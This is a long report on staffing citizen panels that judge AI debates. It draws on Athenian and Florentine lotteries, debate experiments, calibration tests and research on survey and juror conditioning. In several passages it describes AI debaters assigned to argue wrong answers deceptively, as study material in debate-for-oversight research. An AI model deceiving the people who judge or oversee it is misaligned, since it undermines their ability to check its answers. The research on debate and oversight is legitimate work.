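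The fifty called the meetings, but nine chairmen ran them. The president drew the nine by lot for each meeting, one from every other tribe, and they put the items to the meeting and decided the result of each vote. Anyone who wanted to rig a decision would have needed help from both groups, and would not have known long in advance who the nine would be.

Athens also rotated the people who ran its lotteries. The man who hung up the jurors' name tickets during the daily draw got the job by lot, because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.

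On a debate panel, the equivalent tasks would be chairing any discussion, writing up the reasons for a verdict and dealing with the developer's staff. In Ostbelgien the chair can serve for up to six months, while Athens could change its president daily because the job needed little training. A citizen who had to summarise a technical argument for eleven others would probably do it badly the first time, so a turn of a few weeks might suit that task better.

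### Control of the list

All these rules apply only to people whose names are in the draw. In Florence, candidates first had to pass a scrutiny, in which special commissions voted on names from the city's districts and guilds. Successful candidates' names went into bags separated by office, guild and district. The bags stayed locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. A new scrutiny was supposed to take place about every five years, but a group in power that liked the existing bags could delay it.

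How fast power rotated depended on how many men qualified for office, even though the term was two months either way. Klapisch-Zuber puts the number who qualified for the highest offices between 1382 and 1433 at anything from 600 or 700 to 2,000. With 150 openings a year, a man could expect a seat every four or five years at the low estimate and every thirteen at the high one.

Lists also go out of date. After the Black Death of 1348, officials had to open the bags and read out the names to find out who was still alive. A modern pool would lose members who moved away or lost interest, and whoever chose their replacements could change the pool's composition.

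The ruling group in Florence began to tamper with the list long before the Medici came to power. From about 1387 it kept a small bag, the *borsellino*, with the names of men it trusted, and half of the priors from the major guilds were drawn from it. The effect is visible in the records. Officials drew fewer names to fill each seat from the *borsellino* than from the ordinary bags, since nobody had a reason to handpick men whom the *divieti* would exclude. Auditors of a modern lottery could run the same check on different parts of a pool if the organisers recorded every name drawn and every name rejected.

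After Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family, returned from exile in 1434, there was a new scrutiny, with new bags. The Medici relied on officials called *accoppiatori* to preselect candidates, as earlier governments had sometimes done, and in some elections they may have skipped the lottery altogether. Members of the family seldom held office themselves. Terms still lasted only two months, and relatives still could not serve together.

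Belloc and colleagues measured the change by combining office records from 1393 to 1479 with lists of party members and three surveys of household wealth. Before the Medici took over, the draw was effectively random. Afterwards, a man's surname and party predicted much better whether he would get an office. More than a hundred of about five hundred families held office for the first time. Allies of the Medici gained seats, while their opponents lost some or all of theirs.

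An observer who checked only the usual measures of rotation, term lengths and the number of newcomers, would have missed this and concluded that the system was healthy. Power was not dramatically more concentrated than before, and office-holders did not spend longer in office.

Holding office also became more profitable. Before the Medici, each extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in the city's wealth ranking, but this link disappeared in comparisons based only on the luck of the draw. Under the Medici, the rise was 2.85 percentiles per term up to 1457 and 4.54 from then to 1480. Members of the Medici party also received higher interest on their loans to the city.

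The later figures do not prove that holding office made men rich, because the draw was no longer random and the link could reflect who was selected. Belloc and colleagues also count terms from 1427, seven years before Cosimo's return, which probably blurs the comparison. They estimate that the Medici network diverted between 2.75% and 10.6% of direct taxes, but this assumes that rent extraction explains a third of the link between office and wealth. The evidence that the network manipulated the draw is much stronger than the evidence on how much money it gained.

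After the Medici fell, their opponents replaced the lottery in 1495 with a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens, which chose office-holders. When the Medici returned in 1512, they brought the lottery back and controlled it.

Athens had cruder versions of the same problem. The Thirty, an oligarchy that Sparta installed in 404 BCE, filled the Council and the other offices from a thousand candidates they had chosen. They later promised 3,000 citizens a share in government but put off publishing the list, and each time they were about to publish it, they removed some names and added others. Districts also used to draw some of the magistrates and sold the posts, so Athens moved those draws to the tribes but left the Council seats with the districts.

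A few cities tried to limit the power of the people who chose officials. In the Greek city of Mantinea, citizens took turns sitting on the committee that elected magistrates. Under the Florentine system of 1495, electors could not hold the offices they filled. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone note in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that Venice combined lots and votes to choose its doge, the head of state. Owen and Smith add that cities under the Crown of Aragon, in what is now eastern Spain, also used lots to curb factions, mostly to fill offices rather than assemblies.

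Someone will have to write the eligibility rules for a debate panel, set its quotas and decide when to remove a judge for poor work. The power to remove judges is the easiest of these to abuse, because on questions without an answer key a developer could remove the judges it disagreed with and call it quality control. An independent body could hold that power instead, or a committee drawn by lot whose members could not serve as judges.

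### Making up for lost experience

Rapid rotation loses knowledge, and both cities made exceptions to keep some of it. Athens elected its generals and let them serve as often as voters wanted. It also elected the treasurer for military spending, the commissioners of the festival fund and the superintendent of springs. Generals faced a vote ten times a year on whether they were doing their job, and anyone who lost it went on trial. Athens could therefore keep experienced people in office without giving them a secure term.

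Athens once elected a distinguished citizen as the clerk who looked after the Council's documents, but by Aristotle's time it filled the post by lottery. The Assembly elected another clerk, whose only duty was to read documents aloud.

The limits on clerks didn't always work. In *Against Nicomachus* (1930 translation), Lysias points out that nobody could serve the same magistracy twice as under-clerk. Yet Nicomachus, a former under-clerk, had received the job of revising the city's laws, and he and others like him had long controlled important business. Lysias wrote the speech for the prosecution and plays on the jury's snobbery about clerks, but the complaint fits what observers saw in Ostbelgien, where rotating citizens relied on the same permanent secretary.

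Florence kept experienced men in government by moving them between posts. Klapisch-Zuber estimates that the city had to fill about 2,200 posts a year. Perhaps only 1,000 or so people held them, by one historian's calculation, though other estimates go up to 2,500. The *divieti* delayed a man's return to the same office but did not keep him out of politics. Records at the University of Virginia show that one Florentine served on the council of sixteen in 1471, was a consul of the silk guild in 1483, and also joined the council of twelve six weeks into that job.

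Historians describe a political class that formed under rotation, an inner circle of men who held power informally, whatever office they occupied. A re-service ban on a debate panel would have the same gap if former judges could train new ones, write the instructions or select the debates. Some of that might be worth allowing, since former judges know the work, but a ban meant to stop a small group from shaping the verdicts would have to cover those roles.

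Florence also created special bodies outside the ordinary lottery. The Ten of War directed military affairs from 1383, according to the University of Virginia. From 1411, the executive and its advisers picked a council of two hundred from men eligible for the highest offices. Temporary commissions called *balìe* handled emergencies. These proved to be the most dangerous exception, because a *balìa* recalled Cosimo de' Medici in 1434 and exiled his rivals.

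After 1494 the argument in Florence over lots and elections was partly about whether the government could act effectively during constant war, according to *Les fèves et le tirage au sort* (2023). In 1502 the republic elected Piero Soderini standard-bearer of justice for life, a post that had previously changed hands every two months. He held it for ten years, then fled when a Spanish army approached.

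Citizens who judge AI debates have less need of such exceptions. Each debate is complete in itself, as an Athenian trial was, so judges don't have to remember earlier ones. If some experience proves useful, the Greek city of Tarentum offers a milder model. It filled some offices by election, to improve the conduct of business, and others by lot, so that ordinary people had a share. Aristotle adds that a city could also split the holders of a single office this way. A debate panel could likewise reserve a few seats for experienced judges and draw new members by lot for the rest, provided that the experienced judges had no more votes than anyone else.

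## What judges learn from judging many debates

Keeping experienced judges on a panel makes sense only if judging makes people better at it. Returning judges could get used to the procedure, pick up the subject matter, learn to recognise the debaters' tricks, and find out how far to trust their own confidence. Each of these improvements takes a different kind of feedback, and some of that feedback doesn't exist for questions of value.

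### When experience turns into skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs usually go with the same outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People who forecast politics decades ahead meet neither condition, but chess players meet both, because the pieces always move in the same way and a blunder usually has bad consequences within a few moves.

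| What a judge could learn | Feedback it takes | Who could give it on a question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Corrections from staff or other judges | The same people as on any question |
| Subject matter | Reliable information from outside the debate | Fact-checkers, for the factual parts |
| Debaters' tricks | Finding out afterwards which claims were false or misleading | Fact-checkers, for the factual parts |
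| How far to trust one's own confidence | Finding out how often one was right when 60%, 75% or 90% sure | Nobody |

Procedure, meaning how long to read, what to ask and when to stop, is the easiest thing for judges to learn because they can practice it on any debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about short stories they could not read. In a third of the wrong verdicts on debates between people, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the other debater had no chance to reply. Judges can correct that habit without learning the right answer, and the paper suggests requiring one more round. New judges could probably learn most of the procedure in a day of training, so it is a weak reason for long terms.

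Judges also learn about the subject matter as they serve, but much of what they learn comes from debaters who want to win. Carro and colleagues tested whether people apply what they learn from one debate to a related question. After reading a debate, 89 participants answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. This gain is too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, a judge who drew the wrong lesson from one debate would carry it into the next.

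Judges can learn tricks if they find out who was lying. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions in which judges and debaters reviewed debates that had gone wrong. Their judges learned, for example, that a dishonest adviser would deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, so it worked better to put the rival version to the adviser and demand evidence against it. With AI debaters, judges found it useful to ask for a summary of the whole story, because a system defending the wrong answer sometimes gave away the right one.

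These lessons hold only while the debaters stay the same. The judges in that experiment were right 87% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because the model, an early GPT-4, was bad at lying. Knowing its habits would help little against a debater from 2026. A developer that trains its debaters on the panel's verdicts keeps changing them, so the environment is less regular than it appears.

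The lack of an answer key does the most harm to judges' sense of how confident they should be. After a panel judges a hundred debates about whether an AI system should ever lie to spare someone's feelings, its members know the procedure and have heard every argument several times. But nobody has told them that a verdict was wrong, so a judge who felt 90% sure each time can't tell how often they were right. Staff could tell judges how often the others agreed with them, but this would train judges to predict the majority.

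### Experiments with one debate per judge

Carro and colleagues designed their experiments around participants' prior beliefs. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones, for instance about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they answered the specific question again.

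Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who took part in this version of the experiment. People who began with the wrong general belief improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those who began with the right one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. About 21% of participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong.

A further 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy did not improve, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. A fluent case evidently makes people more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate. This is worrying for judges who will hear hundreds of such cases and never learn which answers were right.

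On factual questions, untrained judges already have some idea of when they are right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts people gave with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Feedback would therefore be improving a judgment that people can already make to some extent.

Nobody returned for a second debate, so the design can't show the effect of practice. Carro and colleagues also excluded value questions, reasoning that a debate might well change people's minds on them but that this would not show their judgment had improved.

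### Experiments in which judges came back

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people return to judge again. They screened 650 candidates to find 34 who held the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, each lasting about 11 minutes. On average, a participant completed 8.8 debates and 6.6 adviser sessions.

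Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups gained about seven percentage points from debate, the mainstream group rising from 64.2% to 71.1% and the sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. This is encouraging for a panel drawn by lot, which will always include people who start with opposing views.

The judges were still overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and much worse after sessions with an adviser. These figures pool all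 the sessions, counting a person's first debate the same as their ninth, so they don't show whether practice helped.

The experiment by Michael and colleagues comes closest to training judges on purpose. Between February and August 2023, 19 people at New York University completed 413 sessions, taking turns as debaters and judges. Twelve of them were on the university's debating team, so they started with far more practice than a citizen drawn by lot would.

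The judges got about as much feedback as possible. They saw the right answer after every session, filled in a form on what had persuaded them, and could follow their average score on a leaderboard. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for.

The scoring rule rewards people for stating their real confidence. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is right 70% of the time averages about −0.88 if she always says "70%". If she always says "95%", she averages about −1.35, because each mistake loses her more than four points. Overconfidence can therefore make a skilled judge score worse than someone who says "50%" every time, which earns −1.

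In debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single person argued for one answer. Their stated confidence after debates also came closer to how often they were right. But they were still overconfident when they said they were 90% to 100% sure, despite months of prompt feedback. In debates between AI systems, judges scored −1.20 on average, worse than the −1 they could have got by stopping at the start, though deductions for extra rounds account for part of that.

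Michael and colleagues did not break down accuracy or calibration by how many debates a judge had seen, so it is unknown whether either improved with experience. Comparing early and late sessions would be misleading because the group changed over the months. The researchers added sessions with a single adviser in June and AI debaters in July. Regular feedback sessions also began late, when participants were used to debates between people.

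There may be too little data to tell whether judges improve with practice. Accuracy in the early and late halves of the 154 debates between people would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. But some of the questions were ambiguous, and the researchers put the best achievable accuracy at around 92.5%, only 8.5 points above the judges' average. So a moderate gain from practice would be very hard to detect.

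*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that began between 9 November and 20 December 2023. In them, 21 people made 3,315 judgments on debates and single advisers, or about 158 each. When judges read a finished debate without asking questions, their accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every experiment. Accuracy seems to have levelled off, but the researchers kept changing the questions, prompts and debating models, and harder questions could have hidden an improvement.

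Judges caused only some of the errors. Khan and colleagues read every wrong verdict from the last and largest of the eight experiments. In 67% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, which more practice for the judges would not have fixed. Judges had missed something in 25% of them.

Adding judges had a clearer effect. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A developer that wants better answers to factual questions may gain more from adding judges than from keeping the same ones longer.

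### Practice in forecasting and in court

Short-term forecasting meets Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition well because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws on the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had large numbers of volunteers forecast world events. Some amateurs did much better than their peers and many professionals, and continued to do so for years. They improved with careful practice, and more so in teams. Among forecasters generally, a short training in probability still improved results one to two years later.

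Irving and Askell suggest looking for "superjudges" of debates in the same way. For a citizen panel, the most important question is how long the effect of training lasts. If a short course stays effective for a typical term, a panel could train each newcomer once and still replace members every year. However, the forecasting questions had correct answers, and training in probability would mostly help with the factual parts of a debate about values.

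Experience without good feedback has a poorer record. Irving and Askell mention evidence that experts on politics may forecast worse than people without their expertise. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues cite research showing that legal judges vary a lot and have systematic biases despite long training. A panel that judges value questions is more like a court than a forecasting tournament. A trial judge can learn from an appeal that she got the law wrong, but she rarely finds out whether a witness she believed was lying. Still, these judges may have been even more biased as beginners, so this evidence doesn't prove that practice is useless.

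Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 samples from the New York University experiment. The model became a better judge when they trained it to give the right answer, but a worse one when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. People don't learn as language models do, but the result raises the possibility that newcomers to a panel may not become better judges by listening mainly to longer-serving members.

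### How calibration debates would work

Calibration debates are mixed in with the real ones and have a right answer that the organisers know. They can therefore give judges feedback that debates about values can't.

The organisers first need questions that are hard but have clear answers. Khan and colleagues took theirs from a set of reading questions about old science-fiction stories. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had chosen the right answer and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had. Two AI systems then debate the question in the same format as the real debates, with one defending the most tempting wrong answer. The judge sees only the debate and gives a verdict with a probability. Afterwards the organisers either reveal the answer, so that the judge can learn from it, or withhold it and use the result as a test.

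A debate is hard to reuse once its judges know the answer, because they remember it and can pass it on. Khan and colleagues never showed a judge two questions about the same story in different experiments, which left them with only 200 usable questions. A panel that sits for years would quickly use up that many. Replacing members often helps, because new members can judge debates their predecessors have finished with, provided the old members don't reveal the answers.

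Judges may also recognise the calibration debates, because a question about a character in a science-fiction story is very different from one about lying to spare someone's feelings. People may take more care when they know that someone is checking. Organisers could hide the test inside a real value debate. Two systems might argue about whether a city should ban wood stoves and disagree about how much of the city's smoke comes from them. If the organisers know the figure, they can ask the judge which side was right about the smoke, without grading the verdict on the ban.

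Irving and Askell describe another kind of partial answer key. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers about 5,000 job applications, varying only whether the name sounded white or African American, and the name changed how often employers replied. Nobody can say for certain whether an employer should call a given applicant, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Organisers could prepare two versions of a debate that differ only in such a detail and show each to half of a panel. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the panel learns something about its own bias, even if nobody knows the right verdict.

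### How many calibration debates it takes to test a judge

Suppose one judge gets 60% of factual debates right in the long run and another gets 70%. The organisers don't know which is which, so they set a pass mark of about 65%. The table gives the chance of passing the weaker judge and the chance of failing the stronger one, assuming the debates are equally hard and one result doesn't affect the next.

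| Calibration debates | Pass mark | Chance that the 60% judge passes | Chance that the 70% judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 right | 42% | 23% |
| 50 | 33 right | 24% | 22% |
| 100 | 66 right | 13% | 16% |
| 150 | 98 right | 11% | 9% |
| 240 | 157 right | 5% | 5% |

Twenty debates are far too few for this purpose. Even if all twelve members of a panel had a true accuracy of 70%, two or three would fail. Reducing both error rates to roughly one in ten takes about 150 debates. That would take each judge nearly 19 eight-hour days at an hour per debate, or about 28 hours at the 11 minutes Rahman and colleagues' participants took.

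Showing that a single judge has improved takes even more debates, because both the early and late scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the usual false-alarm rate, the organisers would need about 280 calibration debates early in the judge's term and another 280 late in it. Only a standing panel with a very heavy workload could judge that many.

A group's average accuracy is much easier to measure than one member's. Suppose 300 people each judge 40 debates, including four calibration debates. Four results are too few to estimate one person's accuracy, but the group's 1,200 calibration answers would be enough to estimate its average accuracy to within about three percentage points, if they covered many different debates. The organisers could then compare people in their first month with people in their twelfth, which the experiments so far have not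 done.

### Whether skill on facts carries over to values

Calibration debates are worth the effort only if what judges learn from them helps on questions without a known answer. Irving and Askell don't settle whether it does. They note evidence that expertise often fails to transfer from one field to another, but think the ability to weigh arguments might transfer where knowledge doesn't. They also suspect that debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, so a small improvement in skill could matter a lot for judges near the line between the two.

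The hopeful case is that practice helps judges even in debates about values, because much of such a debate is about facts. Debaters arguing over a ban on wood stoves, for example, will make claims about smoke, costs and illness. A judge who has learned to notice an unanswered point, or a quote that doesn't support the claim beside it, can use that skill on all of these claims. With this training, the judge should at least weigh the right facts.

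Some lessons that judges learn from factual debates are wrong for debates about values. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of those who replied said that they relied mostly on quotes. That is sensible when the answer lies in a text the judges can't see, but having more quotes doesn't show that a side has better values. Michael and colleagues' judges came to vote heavily against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Such a lie is good evidence about which answer to a factual question is wrong, but a debater can exaggerate the harm from stove smoke and still be right that a city should ban the stoves.

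Judges who get feedback also learn to agree with whoever wrote the answers. Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, even when the question was ambiguous, so judging well partly meant guessing how question authors think. This does little harm when the questions are about science-fiction stories. But if a developer's staff wrote the "correct" answers to value questions used for calibration, the citizens would learn to predict the staff's views.

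A fair test of whether calibration training transfers to value debates would randomly assign judges to practice debates with or without answers. Both groups would then judge value debates that contain a hidden factual dispute, along with matched pairs of debates that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. If the trained group did better on the facts and was less swayed by the irrelevant detail, the training would have carried over to the checkable parts of value debates. The experiment could also show whether training had pushed judges' final verdicts away from those of the untrained group, which would be a warning sign, though no experiment can settle whether their values had improved.

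Irving and Askell suggest another check, comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. Organisers could give part of the panel a whole day instead of an hour to judge a few debates about values. If the quick verdicts usually matched the slow ones, the quick ones would deserve more trust. This assumes that longer reflection leads to better verdicts, which is plausible but not certain.

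How organisers use the calibration scores matters as much as the training. AISI asks whether developers should give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and on factual questions that seems right. On value questions, it would give some citizens less say about how an AI should behave because they had judged debates about science fiction poorly. Choosing judges by how well they agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues partly did in picking their 21, would be worse because it would remove people who see the question differently. Organisers could instead ask for separate verdicts on the disputed facts and on the final question, and use the calibration scores to weight only the verdicts on the facts.

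## How long service changes judges, and how to detect drift

Calibration debates can show whether judges are getting better at the facts, but not whether they still weigh values as the rest of the public does. After two years on a panel, a member may weigh them quite differently from a neighbour who has never served, and may not notice the change.

Service can change a panel in several ways. Members learn things that most people don't know, and they pick up habits from the work and from one another. Some lose interest and judge less carefully. Others leave, and because those who leave are rarely a random selection, the panel's overall views can shift even if no member has changed their mind.

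Survey researchers have studied these effects for decades, because many surveys interview the same people repeatedly. Other researchers have used court records to follow jurors who served on more than one trial.

### What people learn from repeated surveys

Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when people's answers change because they have taken part before. One of the largest measured effects is on inflation forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 people a month, about 150 of them new, and each person can take part for up to twelve months in a row. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, followed individuals through their year. After a single interview, people lowered their forecast of next year's inflation by 1.2 percentage points on average. By the twelfth interview, the forecast was 2.6 points lower than at the start,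 and people were 34% less uncertain.

New and returning participants can give very different answers when the news is confusing. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, newcomers expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while returning participants expected 2.4%. Kim and Binder conclude that returning participants no longer represent the general population.

This probably happens because being asked about inflation makes people pay attention to it. Returning participants' forecasts rose and fell with the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning inflation more closely than newcomers' forecasts did. People who were very uncertain at first changed their forecasts most, while those who probably knew more already, such as retired people and those with more education or higher incomes, changed theirs least. A citizen who judges debates about AI and privacy will probably start noticing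 news about those topics too.

Other surveys show much less conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes tests on a panel of over 13,000 Americans who answer about two surveys a month. In November 2019 all of them answered questions about news and politics. Researchers then picked 1,000 people at random and asked them nothing more about those topics for eleven months, while inviting the other 10,855 to six more surveys on them. In August 2020 both groups answered some of the same questions again, and so did a group of new recruits.

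Among people who were often asked about politics, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those the researchers had left alone. If the questions had made people more political, the first figure should have been higher. Pew's explanation is that people exaggerate less once they trust the researchers. Tiredness or haste could have had the same effect, and no outside record shows how much news these people really followed. Official voting records showed no change in turnout after people joined, though members seemed slightly more likely to register to vote.

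The difference between the two surveys probably comes from what they ask and how often. New York Fed participants answer the same question every month, on a subject that many had not thought much about but could easily look up. Pew changes the subject from survey to survey. Kim and Binder also found smaller effects in a University of Michigan survey that leaves months between interviews with the same person. If so, judges would change most if they heard many similar debates in quick succession on an unfamiliar subject. Varied debates with gaps between sessions should change them less, although a few surveys are weak evidence for a rule.

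Inflation is a matter of fact, so surveys of attitudes are a closer match for debates about values. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) studied Australians who answered the same questions about social cohesion in four rounds. It found little support for the theory that people who keep hearing a question think about it between rounds and form firmer opinions. The answers became a better measure of two of the five attitudes studied and a worse measure of one, with no clear change in the other two. People's answers also did not become clearly more consistent.

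The tendency to give socially acceptable answers did increase slightly. The researchers had expected people to become franker as they got used to the survey, and suggest that a sense of belonging to the panel may have had the opposite effect. Members of a debate panel meet the staff and often each other, so they may be more prone to this than people who fill in forms at home.

Conditioning also varies by question. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (*Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, 2017) found it in some items of a long-running US survey. According to Kim and Binder, about 12% of the core items showed an effect at a threshold where chance alone would produce 5%. A debate panel could easily drift on a few kinds of question and stay steady on the rest, and an average over all its verdicts would hide this.

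### Losing interest and leaving

Some practised survey respondents learn to finish faster. NORC, a research organisation that runs large US surveys, notes that they may learn to recognise questions where a "yes" leads to more questions, and answer "no". A debate judge could similarly save time by voting after the first round, or by always trusting whichever side offers more quotes.

Organisers can look for signs of drift. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which covers an Austrian election panel, checked whether people who had completed more rounds were more likely to fail attention checks, rush, say "don't know" or give the same answer all the way down a list. A debate panel could record how long judges spend on each debate and whether their written reasons mention both sides. One weakness of the Austrian check is that, by the 23rd round, the most experienced people were also those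 who had chosen to stay, so the results may reflect who stayed as well as the effect of experience.

The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, shows how much this matters. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. Each address is in the survey for four months, out of it for eight, then in it for four more. In any month, one eighth of the households are having their first interview, another eighth their second, and so on. Each group should represent the whole country, so all eight should give about the same unemployment rate.

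*The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that unemployment in the first half of 2014 was 7.5% among households in their first interview and 6.1% among those in their eighth. The official rate was 6.5%. Bailar documented such differences in 1975, using data from 1968 to 1972, and they have grown since. The gap between first and eighth interviews was half a percentage point between 1976 and 1980 and a full point between 2009 and 2013.

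The groups hardly differ in how many people say they have a job. They differ in how many say they are looking for one, and people without a job count as unemployed only if they are looking or are waiting to return from a layoff. Krueger and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that people get tired of the job search questions and learn to avoid them. The pattern also appears among people who had just become unemployed, and if they had a job the month before, interviewers had not asked them about job search then.

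Refusals and missed interviews explain more of the differences between groups, which jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994, when more households also stopped responding. Krueger and colleagues estimate that non-response accounts for up to 45% of the jump. After the redesign, the bias grew less than half as much among people who answered all eight interviews as among those who missed at least one. Canada's labour force survey also interviews people repeatedly but shows no such bias, and Britain's shows less than half as much. So repeated questioning doesn't always change the results, and apparent effects of experience may largely come from changes in who is still answering.

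Dropout on the New York Fed's survey is heavy too. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch, 2024) analysed answers from 18,961 people, of whom 5,969 completed all twelve months. Participants in their twelfth month were older, more educated and better with numbers than those in their first month. A citizen panel with paid sessions and friendly staff would probably keep more of its members, although dropout was a problem in Ostbelgien too.

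As a simple precaution, organisers can keep everyone's early verdicts. If the people who later left had voted like those who stayed, dropout probably hasn't shifted the panel much. If not, organisers can estimate how much of a later change comes from losing them.

### Jurors with earlier service

American trial lawyers have long believed that jurors become more willing to convict as they gain experience. This would be a good example of professionalization, in which people drawn from the public gradually start to think like the court's regular staff.

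The evidence on how repeated service changes jurors is mixed. In Fayette County, Kentucky, jurors in 1973 were typically on call for a month and could sit on several trials. Across all 175 criminal trials that year, juries with more experienced members were modestly more likely to convict. Experienced jurors also became foreperson more often, but having an experienced foreperson did not predict the verdict. Jurors who convicted in their first trial did not get more trials afterwards, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from prosecutors keeping the jurors they liked.

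Werner, Strube and colleagues (1985), in *Impact of Case Characteristics and Prior Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts*, studied 206 trials in Salt Lake County, Utah, and found that jurors' experience had little influence on verdicts. Features of the case, such as whether the defendant testified, predicted the verdict much better. The exception was small juries with a large share of experienced jurors, which tended slightly to convict. A bigger jury may dilute the effects of individual jurors' experience, which would be a reason to have more than a handful of judges per debate.

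In *The Effect of Jury Experience on Jury Verdicts*, Chastain found no statistically reliable link between experience and verdicts in an Arkansas district's trials of 1978 and 1979. He compared only the least and the most experienced juries. The 44 least experienced juries convicted in 77% of their trials and the 15 most experienced in 87%. That gap is in the direction the lawyers expected but could easily be chance. Chastain concluded that no relationship exists, but his sample is too small to show that.

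A former prosecutor told Chastain that his office tried to open each court session with cases it was very unlikely to lose, because new jurors were more open to the defence. If so, inexperienced juries heard the easiest cases to convict on, which could have hidden a real increase in jurors' willingness to convict as they gained experience. Organisers of a debate panel would create the same problem by starting newcomers on easy debates. All judges should get the same mix of easy and hard debates, at least among those that organisers use to check for drift.

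Jurors' experience may affect sentences more than verdicts. Himelein, Nietzel and Dillehay (1991), in *Effects of Prior Juror Experience on Jury Sentencing*, studied 143 trials in a state court where jurors served for 30 days and also set sentences. Another 101 people rated the severity of each sentence from 1 to 100. Juries with more experienced members gave significantly harsher sentences. Himelein and colleagues suspect that the jurors had grown used to the same judges and prosecutors and had come to doubt that any defendant might be innocent, but they could not test this. Chastain found no link between experience and sentences in Arkansas.

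All these jurors served for weeks or months and heard a few cases each, so the studies are weak evidence about someone who judges hundreds of debates. They also can't show whether the experienced juries were wrong, since newcomers may have been too lenient. Without an independent record of who was guilty, researchers can measure whether verdicts changed but not whether they became more accurate.

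Judges form some habits almost immediately, such as tending to repeat their previous verdict. In eighteenth-century London, a single jury at the Old Bailey, the city's main criminal court, heard an average of 42 trials in a row. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) analysed more than 27,000 of these verdicts, from 1751 to 1808. Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose trial followed a conviction and 59% of those whose trial followed an acquittal. After adjusting for the type of case and comparing verdicts within the same jury, the researchers estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another one by between 6.7% and 14.1%.

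The effect came from the most recent trials and was clearest when two similar cases followed each other, which suggests that jurors were trying to be consistent. It was the same whether or not jurors had served before, so a one-off panel that judges twenty debates in a weekend would probably show it too, and banning long service wouldn't help. Organisers could give each judge the debates in a different random order, so that the effect averages out across the panel.

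### When a changed view is a better one

Drift from the public's views may not be a problem. Citizens' assemblies exist so that people can learn before they decide, and a panel's views may have moved because its members have thought harder.

Inflation forecasts are a useful test because they can later be checked against the true figure. Kim and Binder found that people's average forecasting error was 4.3 percentage points smaller by their twelfth interview. According to Mitchell and colleagues, households with enough practice forecast inflation as well as professional economists do. People with less education, lower incomes and weaker number skills improved faster and by more, so practice also narrowed the gaps between groups.

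Yet *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that researchers should use only each person's first interview. Central banks survey households to find out what ordinary people expect, and most people have not spent a year thinking about inflation for a survey. The change that makes respondents better forecasters therefore makes their answers a worse measure of public opinion.

Organisers have to decide what a verdict should represent. If it should reflect what the public thinks today, they should use each citizen once, with little preparation. If it should reflect what the public would think after hearing the arguments, which is the usual aim of deliberation, then learning is welcome, as long as other citizens would learn the same things given the same information and time.

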